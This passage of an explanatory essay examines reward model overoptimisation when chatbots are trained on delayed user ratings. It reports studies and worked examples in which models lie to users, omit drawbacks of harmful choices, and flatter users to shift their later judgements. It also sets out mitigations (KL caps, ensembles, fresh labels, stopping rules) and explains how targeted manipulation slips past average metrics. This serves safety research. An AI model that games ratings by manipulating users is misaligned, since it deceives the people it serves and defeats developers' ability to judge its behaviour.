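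Williams and colleagues also found that adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to prevent the behaviour, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

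The researchers chose settings where they expected harm, and language models played all the users, so the study doesn't measure how often real training has this effect. It does show that a simple training method can find a small group of exploitable users even when nobody designed it to.

### When training changes the later judge

In another of these settings, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it illustrates how a model can raise a later rating by changing what the rater does in the meantime.

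A policy can also raise its delayed rating by changing the rater's tastes. Suppose regular flattery reduces people's dislike of it, so that each point of flattery adds 0.3 to their later weight on flattery, while bluntness has no effect. With f = 4, the weight rises from −0.5 to +0.7. The flattering policy with q = 1 then gets a delayed rating of 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8, higher than the previous best policy's 3.16. By the users' original standards, its rating would still be 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.

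Better prediction doesn't help here. A perfect predictor would forecast the real rating of 3.8, so a developer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. The danger grows with the delay, because a system has more opportunities to influence someone over three months than over one chat. Myopic training removes only the incentive to prepare the judge over several steps. It is still unclear whether training over longer periods makes manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show a significant increase.

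One precaution is to use judges who have never interacted with the system. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will rate it, so it can't tailor its answers to their individual weaknesses. But a judge who only reads a customer's chat about a television may not know what the customer wanted from the television.

A developer can also check whether the chatbot has changed how its users judge conversations. After three months, users of the new chatbot and a randomly chosen group without it could rate the same set of old conversations. If the chatbot's users rate the flattering ones higher than the other group does, the chatbot has probably changed their standards. The test doesn't show whether the change is good or bad.

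### Staying close to the original policy

A common remedy is to penalise or cap KL divergence. The flattery example shows why this can work. If training only shifts the average quality and flattery of normally distributed replies, by q and f, the divergence is (q² + f²)/2. With a cap of 4 nats, the policy with the highest immediate rating has q = f = 2 and a delayed rating of +1. Without a cap, the policy with the highest immediate rating has a divergence of 8.5 nats and a delayed rating of −1. As the cap loosens, the delayed rating rises to +1 and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.

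In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. The penalty didn't produce a better policy at any given distance from the initial policy, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A cap on average divergence also protects small groups poorly. If the policy moves 8.5 nats for 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the average divergence is 0.17 nats. A developer worried about targeted manipulation would have to measure divergence separately for different kinds of user, and might not know which kinds to compare.

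### Ensembles and cautious scores

Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that a reply has to score well on all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data also reduce overoptimisation, but scaling up isn't always feasible.

Suppose one model gives flattery a weight of +1 and another gives it −0.3. The lower of the two scores is highest when f = 0, so a policy trained on it avoids flattery and earns 2.24. But if both models learned mostly from immediate ratings, their weights might be 0.9 and 1.1. Training on the lower score then gives −0.87, barely better than the −1 from training on immediate ratings.

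Experiments with combining reward models have had mixed results. In a test by Wang and colleagues, judges preferred the trained policy's replies to the original policy's 66.6% of the time after ordinary training. When training used the lower score from two reward models of different families, the preference rate fell to 61.4% and the replies became much longer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found little benefit from averaging the scores of small reward models. With larger models, using either the average or the lowest score helped considerably more.

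### Fresh delayed labels

Wolf and colleagues mainly studied what happens when developers collect new labels on the current policy and retrain the reward model. They ran four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats had negative gold scores, but after four rounds, scores stayed positive at that distance. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, and improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

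Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, from two to three adds 0.41βd, and from three to four adds 0.29βd.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest policy, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with an updated reward model. A developer should therefore keep the original policy rather than rely on repairing an overoptimised one.

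With a three-month delay, four rounds take a year. The newly labelled replies must also be varied enough. If the current policy flatters everyone about equally, so that flattery varies by only 0.1 instead of 1, the standard error of the estimated weight on flattery is ten times larger. The developer would learn that users dislike the replies, but not why. Including some replies from older policies would help.

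Wang and colleagues tested fresh labels during training. For a random sample of replies, they replaced the proxy's score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the reply by too much. They used a smaller penalty when checks were more frequent, to keep the expected penalty the same. Checking 2% of replies raised the judges' preference from 66.6% to only 67.2%, while checking 20% raised it to 71.4%. They also tried to save labels by checking replies on which two reward models disagreed, but this was about as effective per check as choosing replies at random.

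Frequent checks are realistic when another model provides the gold score. Training used about 307,000 replies, so checking 20% of them requires about 61,000 evaluations, and checking 2% requires about 6,000. Few developers could collect that many delayed ratings, and they would arrive long after training had ended. A simulator could provide hindsight feedback sooner, but its errors would become part of the target.

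### Deciding when to stop

The best time to stop optimising is when the target evaluation peaks, but nobody can see that peak at the time if the evaluation arrives months later. A developer could fit α and β to delayed ratings of slightly optimised policies and calculate the peak. Suppose α is 1 and the true β is 0.5, but the developer estimates 0.4. The calculated peak for reinforcement learning is then at 20 nats instead of 7.4. Stopping there gives a score of 1.12 instead of 1.36, so a large error in distance reduces the gain by only 18%. This calculation is valid only if the formula holds for delayed evaluations, which nobody has tested.

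A more direct method is to save versions of the policy at several distances, randomly assign users to them, and keep the one with the best ratings three months later. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes roughly 180 ratings per version, or about 900 for five versions. The developer waits three months only once, rather than after every adjustment. Starting with the less optimised versions would limit the harm to users but take longer.

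Even this method depends on the judges staying the same. If users' dislike of flattery wears off, the most flattering version may have the best ratings after three months, and the developer would keep it.
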